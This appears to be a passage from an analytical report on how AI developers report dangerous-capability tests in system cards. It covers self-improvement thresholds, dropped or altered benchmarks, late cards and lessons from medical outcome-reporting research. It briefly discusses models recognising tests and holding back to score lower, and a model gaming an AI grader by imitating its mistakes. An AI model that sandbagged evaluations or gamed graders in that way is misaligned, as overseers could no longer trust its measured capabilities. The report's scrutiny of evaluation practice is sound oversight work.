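total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

If coding and experiments are 60% of the work and become ten times faster, research as a whole becomes 2.2 times faster. If they are only 40% of the work, it becomes 1.6 times faster. The same model, with the same test scores, would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold of doubling progress at the first company but not the second. If AI helps with less than half of the work, progress can't double, however good the model is at that part.

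Companies can estimate these shares from their own records. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes data that OpenAI published in September 2026. OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 workdays of work by AI agents for every eight hours of human labour. The median researcher using coding agents used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents had taken on more of the coding, experiments and troubleshooting, but they rarely did high-level planning.

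This measure is closer to OpenAI's definition of "High" than a Kaggle medal count is. But it measures effort, and 3.1 days of agent work may save a researcher far less than 3.1 days if much of it fails or needs checking. Outsiders also can't repeat the measurement.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI concluded in the GPT-5.6 card that none of that family's three models reached High for self-improvement. With GPT-6.2, it decided that Astra reached High and the smaller model, Sol, did not. It calls Astra the first such model it has released externally, which does not rule out that an internal model reached High earlier.

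Mowshowitz's review on thezvi quotes the descriptions of the five tests in the card:

| Test | What the model does | Relation to public tests |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Finds out why an OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs | Private |
| KernelGen 1P | Writes a faster program for a calculation on an OpenAI chip | Private; resembles one RE-Bench task |
| NanoGPT | Cuts the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy | Resembles a public programming contest; rules unconfirmed |
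| PostTrainBench Lite | Improves a trained language model on a given task within a fixed budget | Altered form |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Builds a model from competition data and refines it | Altered form |

OpenAI calls the top two "Initial Stage" evaluations and the other three "Secondary Stage". Public tests influenced these five self-improvement tests more than they influenced OpenAI's tests for the Critical biology threshold. At least two of the five are versions of public tests, and all three in the secondary stage are related to a public test. Public tests therefore contributed meaningfully to the decision, but only after OpenAI had changed them.

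How much each test counted is unconfirmed. Mowshowitz singles out NanoGPT, on which he saw a huge jump. He doesn't think the five tests give a complete picture, but considers them good enough when combined with OpenAI staff's experience of using the model internally, which outsiders lack.

OpenAI placed Astra and Sol on opposite sides of a threshold, though public scores alone would probably not have led anyone to separate them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol comes within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test from the company Cognition, at about a fifth of the cost. Mowshowitz also found the gap between them very small on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index. OpenAI must therefore have given more weight to other evidence. That could be sound, since AI research demands more than coding, but readers have to trust OpenAI on where the threshold lies.

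Private evidence is less worrying when a company uses it to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, because doing so only adds to the company's obligations. OpenAI reports that it expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and tightened containment during training and testing. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting the result, though in doing so the company also advertises the model's research skills.

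The finding that Sol is below "High" deserves more scrutiny, because it spared OpenAI from having to classify the model as "High". A model that recognises a test and holds back will score too low, which can make a "below High" finding wrong but not a "High" one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. It is unconfirmed whether Sol did too.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

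In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it believed that internal use of the model did not double the pace of its AI research. Mowshowitz disputes this in his review of the card on thezvi, relying mostly on Anthropic's own numbers.

The card's central estimate is that AI progress was running at 1.88 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted the data 100 times, 32 of the fits gave a factor of two or more. The estimate appears to compare the current slope of AECI scores with the earlier slope. Anthropic used to describe the recent gains as a one-time jump but now says a lasting change in slope explains them better.

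According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated a few days before the release that AI research inside Anthropic had accelerated by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. METR's central figure is nearly identical to the previous one, and both are just under the threshold.

However, METR's figure refers to a newer internal model that Anthropic calls Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. A stronger model should speed up research more, so METR's 1.9 may be too high for Mythos 5.2. On the other hand, the version of Model 3 that METR tested was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model to stay below the threshold. The difference between the versions is weak evidence for that, because later training can also reduce a skill by accident. Weakening the released version would also have been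 an odd way to slow research inside Anthropic if staff could keep using the stronger one.

The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. The estimate of 1.88 is enough if Anthropic only needs a best estimate below two, but not if it has to rule out a doubling, because the interval reaches 2.28. Mowshowitz takes the stricter view, which seems right because a safety threshold is meant to bring in precautions before the danger is certain.

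The slope may also be measuring the wrong thing. It shows how fast Anthropic's models are improving, whatever the cause, so more computing power or staff would steepen it too. Mowshowitz himself allows in his GPT-6.2 review that part of the change may come from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI in resources and shifting its focus. The threshold concerns acceleration by AI, so the true figure could be well below 1.88. METR's estimate measures that acceleration more directly, which makes its similar result awkward for Anthropic.

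One day after the release, Anthropic changed its position in an update to its S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public in the United States. It said it had determined that the threshold was met. For the policy to apply, the company must "observe or expect" the specified acceleration, and Anthropic based its determination on what it expected from future models. The two documents are technically compatible, since the card concerns Mythos 5.2 and the filing concerns later models, but someone who read only the card would have misunderstood Anthropic's position.

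METR's other evidence on Mythos 5.2 also depended heavily on Anthropic. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research at Anthropic. It also relayed two results from Anthropic: the model solved "a clear majority" of a set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work, and nearly saturated a long internal task on which earlier models had managed half to three quarters. These sound more relevant than any public test of AI research. Mowshowitz has the impression that METR could run few tests of its own, so its report is only partly an independent check.

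No public test of AI research is confirmed to have influenced Anthropic's decision. Public benchmarks could have influenced it only through the AECI, which combines many scores, so any one of them has little effect on the total. If Anthropic had reported RE-Bench, readers could have compared Mythos 5.2 with Google's models on engineering tasks that take a few hours, but they would still have needed Anthropic's internal data to judge whether its research had sped up by a factor of 1.9 or 2.1.

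## Tests dropped between model generations, and cards that came late or not at all

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it used six tests of its own choosing to judge whether the model could speed up AI research. By the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it had dropped five of them and rewritten the sixth. It published reasons for only some of these changes. The two models' cards have no test of this ability in common, so readers can't tell from them how much better Astra is at AI research than GPT-5.

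A drop counts as announced if the developer publicly said it was retiring the test and gave a reason. It counts as silent if the test just stopped appearing. Drops are hard to date exactly because a developer may publish several cards between two flagship models, some of them for coding models or smaller versions. The table therefore gives the last card known to include each public test and the earliest card known to lack it.

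| Developer | Test | Last card with it | Last score | First card without it | Reason given | Replacement | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5, August 2025 | 77.9%, in a later launch post | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Flawed and leaked problems | None at first | Silent, announced three months later |
| OpenAI | SWE-Lancer | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 79.9% | GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | None found | None | Silent |
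| OpenAI | PaperBench | GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | In a chart only | GPT-5.5, 2026 | None found | Private debugging test | Apparently silent |
| OpenAI | CVE-Bench | GPT-5.5, 2026 | Unconfirmed | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Saturation | Four newer public tests | Announced |
| OpenAI | DNA design tasks from Nucleobench | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 11.3% | Unconfirmed | Another AI model does the scoring | Private tests with laboratory data | Announced |
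| Anthropic | LAB-Bench subsets | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Unconfirmed | Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | None found | Unconfirmed | Apparently silent |
| Anthropic | SWE-bench Verified, hardest problems | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Unconfirmed | Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | None found | Tracking of general ability | Apparently silent |
| Google DeepMind | WMDP | Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Unconfirmed | Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | None found | Unconfirmed | Apparently silent |
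| Google DeepMind | InterCode-CTF | Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Unconfirmed | Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | None found | Larger private set | Apparently silent |

The entries for GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Anthropic and Google DeepMind come from two Future of Life Institute sheets, dated November 2025 and July 2026, and still need checking against the cards. The Institute's staff summarised the safety chapters, so they could have missed a score elsewhere in a card. The word "apparently" marks claims, based on these summaries, that a developer dropped a test.

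### How OpenAI replaced its AI-research tests

OpenAI changed its set of self-improvement tests a little with almost every card, and then nearly all at once.

| Test | GPT-5, Aug 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex, Dec 2025 | GPT-5.5, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| SWE-Lancer (public) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
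| PaperBench (public) | Yes | 10 papers | 10 papers | No | No |
| MLE-bench (public) | Yes | 30 competitions | 30 competitions | 30 competitions | Revised, 72 problems |
| OpenAI PRs (private) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OPQA (private) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monorepo-Bench (private) | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Internal Research Debugging (private) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| KernelGen 1P and NanoGPT (OpenAI's versions) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
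| PostTrainBench (public) | No | No | No | No | Lite version |

For GPT-5, four of the six tests were public. By December 2025, two of four were public, and both were run on part of the set. For GPT-5.5, one of four was public. For Astra, two of five were public, but OpenAI had altered both.

OpenAI left SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs, out of its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2-Codex and gave no reason. A month earlier, VentureBeat had reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 79.9% on the test, up from 66.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex.

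Some of the changes to private tests look like renamings or expansions. Monorepo-Bench, for example, works much like OpenAI PRs, but inside one large internal repository.

OpenAI made a big change to its tests with GPT-5.6. In the Astra card, it says that it wanted realistic tasks that newer models could attempt from start to finish, that Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated, and that some OPQA problems turned out to be unsolvable under the test's conditions.

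OPQA had only 20 problems, so if five had no solution, a perfect model would have scored 75%. OpenAI hasn't said how many were impossible. In December 2025, it cited OPQA and three other tests as evidence that GPT-5.2-Codex was below the "High" threshold for self-improvement. The OPQA result was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, though nothing suggests that OpenAI knew this at the time or that a corrected test would have changed the decision.

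### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. Academic researchers had collected the bugs, and in 2024 OpenAI had programmers screen out problems that were vague or unfairly graded. The remaining 500 became the usual way to compare coding models. For each problem, the model reads a bug report and changes the code, which must then pass hidden tests.

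OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified on GPT-5 and reported the result in the self-improvement section of that model's system card. Three months later it published the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, dated November 19, 2025. Its table of contents lists SWE-Lancer, PaperBench, MLE-bench, two private tests and an outside evaluation by METR under self-improvement, but not SWE-bench Verified.

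OpenAI still ran SWE-bench Verified on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and reported a score of 77.9% on all 500 problems in its launch post, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex. A launch post counts as a published document, so the cell for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is still "reported". However, OpenAI used the test to advertise the model's coding skill and no longer to assess its risk.

OpenAI gave its public explanation on February 23, 2026, when it released an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of these problems, flawed hidden tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

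Leaked problems make a model look better than it is, and bad grading makes it look worse. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed about 110 problems, so bad grading could account for up to three-quarters of its failures. If the 82 flawed tests rejected every correct answer, a model that repaired every bug would score 83.6%, and a higher score would suggest that it had memorised the expected answers.

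OpenAI deliberately audited problems that models often failed, where bad grading was most likely to turn up. The audit therefore provides little evidence about the other 362 problems, and the 59.4% rate of broken problems can't be applied to the whole benchmark. Epoch AI separately rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

OpenAI did announce the retirement, but about three months after removing the test from its safety card. A coder who compared the cards in December 2025 would have recorded a silent drop and had to correct the entry in February.

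### PaperBench, without an explanation

OpenAI also created PaperBench, which tests whether a model can reproduce AI papers, and dropped it in a very different way. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*, published on December 18, 2025, reports GPT-5.2-Codex's result on the 10 papers (out of 20) that need less than 10 gigabytes of outside data. The model had one attempt per paper and no web browsing, and it achieved the best result of any OpenAI model up to then.

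OpenAI then apparently dropped PaperBench. In the contents of its GPT-5.4 Thinking card, it lists Monorepo-Bench and MLE-bench first under self-improvement, so the set was already changing. The Future of Life Institute lists four self-improvement tests for GPT-5.5, and PaperBench is not among them. When OpenAI explained its new set of tests in the Astra card, it didn't mention PaperBench. It may have dropped the test because it generally prefers realistic tasks to older ones, but reproducing a whole research paper is already fairly realistic.

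The audit of SWE-bench Verified gave outsiders a specific claim to check. They could inspect the flawed problems, disagree with OpenAI's count, or ask another company why it still used the benchmark. With PaperBench, they can see that OpenAI stopped reporting results, but not whether it found faults in the test, found it too expensive to run, or had some other reason. They also don't have the next score in a series that had just reached a new high.

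### OpenAI's cyber and biology tests

OpenAI has been more forthcoming about changes to its cyber tests, which it summarizes in the GPT-5.2-Codex addendum. It introduced its private Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks, with o3 in April 2025. In July it removed trivial challenges from its capture-the-flag set and added newer ones. It expanded the Cyber Range from two scenarios to five in August and expanded it again in November.

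OpenAI also used to report capture-the-flag results at high-school, college and professional level. By December it reported only the professional level, explaining that models had improved and that it was investing in more rigorous tests. GPT-5-Codex had scored 50% on the professional challenges and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 76%, and GPT-5.5 saturated them in 2026.

In the Astra card, OpenAI retired the capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, a public test of flaws in web applications, calling both saturated. CVE-Bench appeared in the November 2025 card, so OpenAI used it for less than a year. It ran 34 of the 40 challenges because it had trouble moving the rest to its own systems. OpenAI didn't publish a final CVE-Bench score for Astra, so readers have to check older cards to see how close its models came to the maximum.

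OpenAI replaced the dropped tests with ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro and SRE-Bench, which are all public and harder, an improvement for outsiders. At least two, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro, had already appeared in the GPT-5.6 Sol card, so readers can track the change from one flagship to the next. The Astra card covers both ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which OpenAI's launch post had left unclear.

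OpenAI replaced VulnLMP, a private test involving an open-ended search for flaws in hardened software, with the new automated tests and work by experts. It also ran the Cyber Range, a private test with 15 scenarios, on GPT-5.5, but that test is neither among Astra's cyber tests nor on the list of retired ones. OpenAI may have explained its removal in the GPT-5.6 card.

Developers sometimes publish results that show a decline, as OpenAI did for the Cyber Range. In the December 2025 addendum, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine of the 11 scenarios, GPT-5.2 Thinking passed seven and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight. OpenAI published the results for every scenario, including two that the older model passed and both newer models failed.

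OpenAI handled the change in its biology tests best. It retired two private or partly private tests of biological design but reported Astra's results on them one last time, alongside those on their replacements. In one of the retired tests, the model designs DNA sequences that should bind strongly to certain proteins. The tasks came from the public collection Nucleobench, and OpenAI compared the model's designs with those of a freely available program. Astra won 11.3% of the comparisons and GPT-5.6 Sol won 13.7%, both far below OpenAI's 90% warning level.

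The scoring was flawed. Nobody made the DNA in a laboratory; another AI model, BPNet, predicted how well each design would bind. A stronger model could therefore raise its score by imitating BPNet's mistakes, and OpenAI expected this to become harder to detect as its models improved. OpenAI published this objection together with the last low scores.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic's two apparent drops occurred between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Finding the exact point would require checking the cards for the models Anthropic released in between, including Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

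The biology list for Sonnet 4.5 includes a subset of LAB-Bench. The Future of Life Institute's list for Opus 4.7 has the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the long-form virology tasks and the test of evading DNA screening, but not LAB-Bench. It adds a test of biological sequence design that Anthropic ran with the company Dyno Therapeutics. Epoch AI had already judged LAB-Bench largely saturated in mid-2025, which would have been a good reason to drop it, whether or not Anthropic gave that reason.

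Anthropic also appears to have dropped the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, and these probably overlap with the hard ones. If so, bad grading affected Anthropic's subset more than the benchmark as a whole. It's unclear whether Anthropic stopped reporting the subset before or after OpenAI published the audit.

For Opus 4.7, Anthropic still ran its own AI-research tasks but reported the results only as background. It based its threshold decision on the trend in general ability and on staff judgement of the model's daily work.

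Anthropic kept Cybench even though it was saturated, with Opus 4.7 solving 96% of the 35 challenges on the first attempt. Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had saturated nearly all tests of this kind, but it ran the same set as for Mythos Preview to keep the two models comparable. Publishing a saturated score with a warning does readers no harm and avoids leaving them to wonder why the test disappeared.

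Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on several sets of hacking challenges: easy ones from InterCode-CTF, medium ones made in-house, and hard ones from the training site Hack The Box. For Gemini 3 Pro, the Institute lists only the private "key skills" tests, which Google had expanded from 8 challenges to 50, adding a second version that simulates complete attacks. A larger private set may well measure danger better, but outsiders can no longer compare any of the results with another company's.

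WMDP also appears in the sheet for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not in the one for Gemini 3 Pro. This drop is the least certain in the table, because the Institute describes Google's external biology benchmarks as "including" LAB-Bench and the VCT, so there may have been others. If Google did drop WMDP, little would be lost, because the test is weak and largely saturated.

Google DeepMind has the best record of repeating tests between model generations. It ran RE-Bench on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each time, it left out two tasks and ran the models with METR's software, minimally changed. The strict count gives no credit for a partial set, but this series is more useful than OpenAI's because readers can compare several models on one measure and see that Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 3 Pro.

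xAI shows no confirmed drop between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, whose cards date from August 20 and November 17, 2025. For Grok 4, the Future of Life Institute lists WMDP, BioLP-bench, a text-only version of the VCT and Cybench. The list for Grok 4.1 again contains WMDP, the text-only VCT and Cybench, as well as protocol troubleshooting, which fits BioLP-bench. It also has two new subjects, understanding scientific papers and genetic cloning, which match two LAB-Bench subsets. xAI therefore seems to have added biology tests while Anthropic was dropping them.

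It is unconfirmed whether xAI kept this set for its newer models. The Institute collected evidence until June 3, 2026, but still assessed xAI on the Grok 4.1 card, which was then more than six months old. xAI may have published no fuller card since, or the Institute may have considered Grok 4.1 the right model to assess.

### Tests that change under the same name

A test can also change while keeping its name, which a table of test names would miss. The most visible case is MLE-bench, which OpenAI published in 2024 with 75 competitions. OpenAI later reported results on 30 of them, and now uses a revised version with 72 problems. For the revision, OpenAI kept the most informative old tasks, replaced the others with problems from 2025 and 2026, and gave the model up to three chances to see its score on the hidden data and improve.

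The VCT has changed less noticeably. In December 2025, OpenAI described its version as 350 questions that SecureBio had kept private. For Astra, OpenAI reports 322 questions and doesn't comment on the difference. If SecureBio or OpenAI just removed 28 questions, Astra's 55.8% could correspond to between 51% and 59% on the longer version. That could hide a small improvement or create the appearance of one, but it wouldn't hide a large improvement.

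The comparison with human experts has also changed. On the VCT, OpenAI compared its models with the median virologist (22.1%) in December 2025 but compared Astra with the 80th percentile (31%). On the open-ended ProtocolQA test, it called 54% the experts' consensus score in the December addendum and their 80th percentile in the Astra card. The two labels could both be correct by coincidence, but otherwise OpenAI mislabelled the figure in one of the cards.

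Newer tests are changing too. OpenAI ran an updated version of ExploitGym with 869 flaws, whereas Anthropic's published results for Mythos Preview cover 898. OpenAI limited how much text the model could produce but not how long it could run, while Anthropic's run had a two-hour limit. These differences make the two companies' scores less comparable, even though the test has the same name.

For ExploitBench, OpenAI adopted a scoring rule closer to the public leaderboard's and updated its own systems, which it says slightly raised scores overall. It also changed how it grades SEC-bench Pro after finding that the public grader misjudged the causes of some flaws, and reported the problem to the test's maintainer. A careful tester should make such corrections, but someone who compares a score from the GPT-5.6 Sol card with one from the Astra card may mistake a change of method for progress.

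### Meta's move from Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Meta's record has changed more than any other company's, mostly for the better. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it had run expert-designed tests of whether the model could help attackers use chemical or biological weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta didn't disclose the scope of those tests or how it ran them, and it didn't assign the model a risk level. It gave almost as little detail about its cyber testing and didn't mention AI research.

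A year later, Meta published a safety report for Muse Spark that assesses severe risks on pages 15 to 70, with 19 pages on chemical and biological risk, 16 on cyberattack, and 21 on loss of control. Meta tested a helpful-only version alongside the released one, compared the results with those of other models, and described the software and computers it used.

Meta also reported that Muse Spark without safeguards met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, because Meta couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help with one of its threat scenarios. It rated the remaining risk with safeguards as "moderate or lower". Meta ran its most sensitive tests on an isolated cluster without outside tools and said the scores were therefore a lower bound.

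The Institute names one public test in the report, MLE-bench, and says that Meta removed MLE-bench's competitions from its training data and blocked internet access during the test. Meta has therefore gone from no confirmed public test to at least one, and the full report probably includes more. In the July 2026 index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place overall, although the panel gave it a D+ for risk assessment.

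Llama 4 and Muse Spark also illustrate a weakness of counting dropped tests. A company that reports no tests can't drop any, so Meta has no recorded drops for the year in which it disclosed the least. A developer's record of dropped tests is only meaningful alongside the range of tests it reports.

### Late and missing cards

A developer that releases a model without a card, and publishes no scores elsewhere, omits every available test. A late card has the same effect until it appears, and many people are deciding whether to use the model during that time.

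| Model | Release | Card | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025, as an experimental version | Mid-April 2025, about three weeks later | The first release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None | Not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025, six weeks later | None found |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Full safety report promised at launch | The report would follow soon |

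Google told TechCrunch in April 2025 that it considered Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. The public could already use it. An experimental label doesn't make a model less useful to someone who wants to misuse it, though it may be a good reason to expect the model to change.

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1, also given to TechCrunch, was that it wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get its own card. This argument is more substantial, because if OpenAI had already tested a stronger model and found it safe to release, a weaker one would probably add little risk. But readers need some scores to confirm that the model is weaker in the relevant fields, since a model can be worse overall but better at programming. OpenAI also decided for itself what counted as a frontier model.

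xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any safety results. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said at the time that it had run dangerous-capability tests on the model, so xAI seems to have had results that it hadn't published. When the card appeared six weeks later, it included scores on several public tests. In a table that ignores dates, Grok 4 therefore looks about as well documented as some models whose cards came out on the day of release. Each column should show the date of the card next to the date of the model.

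California's SB 53, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, now requires risk summaries "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. A six-week delay like Grok 4's would now probably break the law if the company and model were large enough to be covered. The argument about GPT-4.1 would also depend on the law's computing threshold rather than on what the company called the model.

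Muse Wonder is the clearest case from 2026 of a model released before its full safety report. At its October launch, Meta published refusal rates and promised the full report. It gave no results from public dangerous-capability tests, though it had published a detailed report on Muse Spark only half a year earlier. Whether the launch complied with SB 53 depends on what else Meta published that day, since a few pages of summaries could satisfy the law.

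Some cards that seem to be missing are in another document. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, for instance, share an appendix to the Astra card. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro covers severe risks in a single page, and most of the detail is in the longer report on Gemini 3 Pro. Google did publish new findings for the later model, including that its cyber skills had increased without reaching the first capability level, but the short card includes few of the tests behind that judgement.

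The five developers nevertheless publish more than most of their competitors. The Institute found no mention of tests for biological, cyber or AI-research risk for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. The Chinese company Z.ai published a CyberGym score of 43.2% for GLM-5, but as a measure of general ability, not as part of a risk assessment.

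## Why a test may be missing, and how to recognise selective reporting

When a test disappears from a developer's system cards, readers can usually work out roughly when it was dropped but not why. At least eight explanations are plausible, and only two of them are selective reporting. The explanations would produce gaps in different places and at different times, so outsiders can partly tell them apart.

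### Eight explanations

The most serious possibility is that the developer is hiding a dangerous result to avoid the safeguards that crossing a threshold would require. The staff who see the score may be the only people who know the test took place. McCaslin and colleagues cite similar conduct by companies in other industries. Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars.

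A developer may instead leave out a test to hide a weak result, since companies don't want to publicise a table in which a rival wins. It can do this without lying, by choosing from dozens of public tests and reporting only those on which its model does well.

One of the more innocent explanations is saturation, which gives a developer good reason to switch to a harder test. But developers don't always use the word consistently. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025), points out that Anthropic called its LAB-Bench evaluation saturated in the Claude Sonnet 3.7 card and said it could no longer rule out danger. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic didn't mention this and said only that its models were below the threshold.

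A test may also be missing because it is broken or because its questions leaked into training data. A developer that knows this would mislead readers by reporting the score, so withdrawing the score is responsible. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is an example.

A lack of time or computing is a plausible reason for a missing test. McCaslin and colleagues describe in-house teams and outside testers working under intense time pressure to meet commercial release dates. A multiple-choice quiz runs quickly, but some hacking tests take hours of computing for each attempt. When time is short, it makes sense to run the tests that will inform the release decision.

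Developers sometimes omit a test because it is irrelevant to their threat model, which is their account of how an attack would happen. OpenAI, for example, focuses on practical laboratory skill, so it has little reason to report a quiz on DNA sequences.

Developers can also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Some details of a weapons test could help an attacker, and attackers could use a high score to choose a model. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave such details out of the model card, show them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the card.

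Finally, the company may already treat the threshold as crossed, in which case its staff can turn to tests for the next one.

| Explanation | Where gaps should appear | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a dangerous result | In models just below a threshold, soon after scores rise | Outsiders get ordinary scores on the omitted tests, or the developer publishes equally alarming results |
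| Hiding a weak result | On tests where rivals lead, mostly in hacking and AI research | The developer publishes its declines and defeats |
| Saturation | Soon after scores approach the maximum, at several developers at about the same time | The last score was far from the maximum, or no harder test replaced the old one |
| Broken or leaked test | In all the developer's documents at once, whatever the score | The developer still advertises its score, or nobody else can find the fault |
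| Cost | On long tests with complicated set-ups | A cheap quiz is missing from a card that includes expensive tests |
| Irrelevant to the threat model | From the developer's first card onwards, in line with its policy | The developer used to report the test under the same policy |
| Secrecy | In biology and chemistry, and in questions and transcripts more than in scores | The score is missing although the questions are public, or no outside body has seen the details |
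| Threshold already crossed | After the company declares the threshold crossed, in that field only | The gap opened before the declaration, or includes a model that the company places below the threshold |

A high score on an omitted test fits three of these explanations: the developer is hiding a dangerous result, the test is saturated, or the model has already crossed the threshold. An outsider who runs a missing test and gets an alarming result therefore hasn't shown that the developer hid anything. The timing of the omission is better evidence, because we would expect a company hiding a dangerous result to drop the test while it still claims to be below the threshold, and a company that no longer needs the test to drop it only after it stops making that claim.

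A test may be missing for more than one reason at once. A company may be right that a test is saturated and also be relieved to stop publishing the score. Outsiders can at best show that which tests a company omits depends on the results, but they can't show what the staff intended.

### How medicine finds missing results

A drug trial usually measures many outcomes, such as pain, blood pressure and side effects. If the researchers publish only the ones that came out well, the drug looks better than it is. To detect this, someone needs a list of the outcomes the researchers planned to measure, written before they knew the results.

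For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found such lists in the paper files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg. The committees had approved 274 randomised trials in 1994 and 1995, and 102 of these had led to a journal article. Chan and colleagues compared each trial's plan with its articles and identified 3,736 outcomes. They counted an outcome as fully reported only if the article contained enough data for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials.

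The median trial incompletely reported 50% of its efficacy outcomes and 65% of its harm outcomes. For efficacy outcomes, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high when the result was statistically significant as when it was not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.0). For harm outcomes, the odds were 4.7 times as high (1.8 to 12.0). If researchers fully reported half of the non-significant outcomes, for example, these ratios would mean that they fully reported 71% of the significant efficacy outcomes and 82% of the significant harm outcomes.

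In 51 of the 82 trials that named a primary outcome (62%), the plan and the article differed on it in a major way. In some, the researchers had dropped or demoted the planned outcome, and in others they had introduced a new one.

Asking the researchers was much less reliable than reading their plans. Of the 49 who answered a questionnaire, 42 at first denied having any unreported outcomes, but the documents showed that all 42 had some. Researchers who explained why they had left out efficacy outcomes cited lack of statistical significance, lack of clinical importance and lack of journal space for 7 of 23 trials each. Chan and colleagues found no significant link between the size of the bias and who had paid for the trial.

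Reviewers often have only the published article, so the Outcome Reporting Bias In Trials project (ORBIT) created a scale from A to I for assessing missing outcomes. *Assessing the potential for outcome reporting bias in a review* (Dwan, Gamble and colleagues, 2010) explains the scale with a worked example. At least two people independently use the methods section, the other outcomes and their knowledge of the field to judge whether the researchers probably measured the missing outcome. For instance, an article that gives the length of hospital stays but not the number of admissions is suspicious, because the researchers must have recorded admissions.

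ORBIT examined Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on a treatment, and found that a third included at least one trial highly suspected of outcome reporting bias. In *Outcome Reporting Bias in Trials (II)*, Kirkham estimates that of 42 meta-analyses with statistically significant results, 8 would have lost significance after correcting for this bias, and another 11 had overstated the treatment's effect by more than 20%.

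The scale helps more with finding suspicious gaps than with explaining them. Dwan and colleagues graded ten asthma trials that lacked one or both of the outcomes they wanted, then contacted the trial researchers. Nine teams replied. The replies confirmed the grade in three of four cases for lung function but in only one of eight for hospital admission. In three of those eight, every patient was in hospital throughout the study, so there were no admissions to count.

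ORBIT has a separate scale for harms because the bias works in the opposite direction. According to *Assessment of outcome reporting bias in studies included in Campbell systematic reviews*, the concern with benefits is that non-significant results are missing, while the concern with harms is that missing data hide the damage a treatment does. *Selective reporting bias of harm outcomes within studies* found that 79 of 92 Cochrane reviews lacked full data on the main harm. Dangerous-capability scores could be biased in either direction, so a reviewer has to decide in advance which bias to look for.

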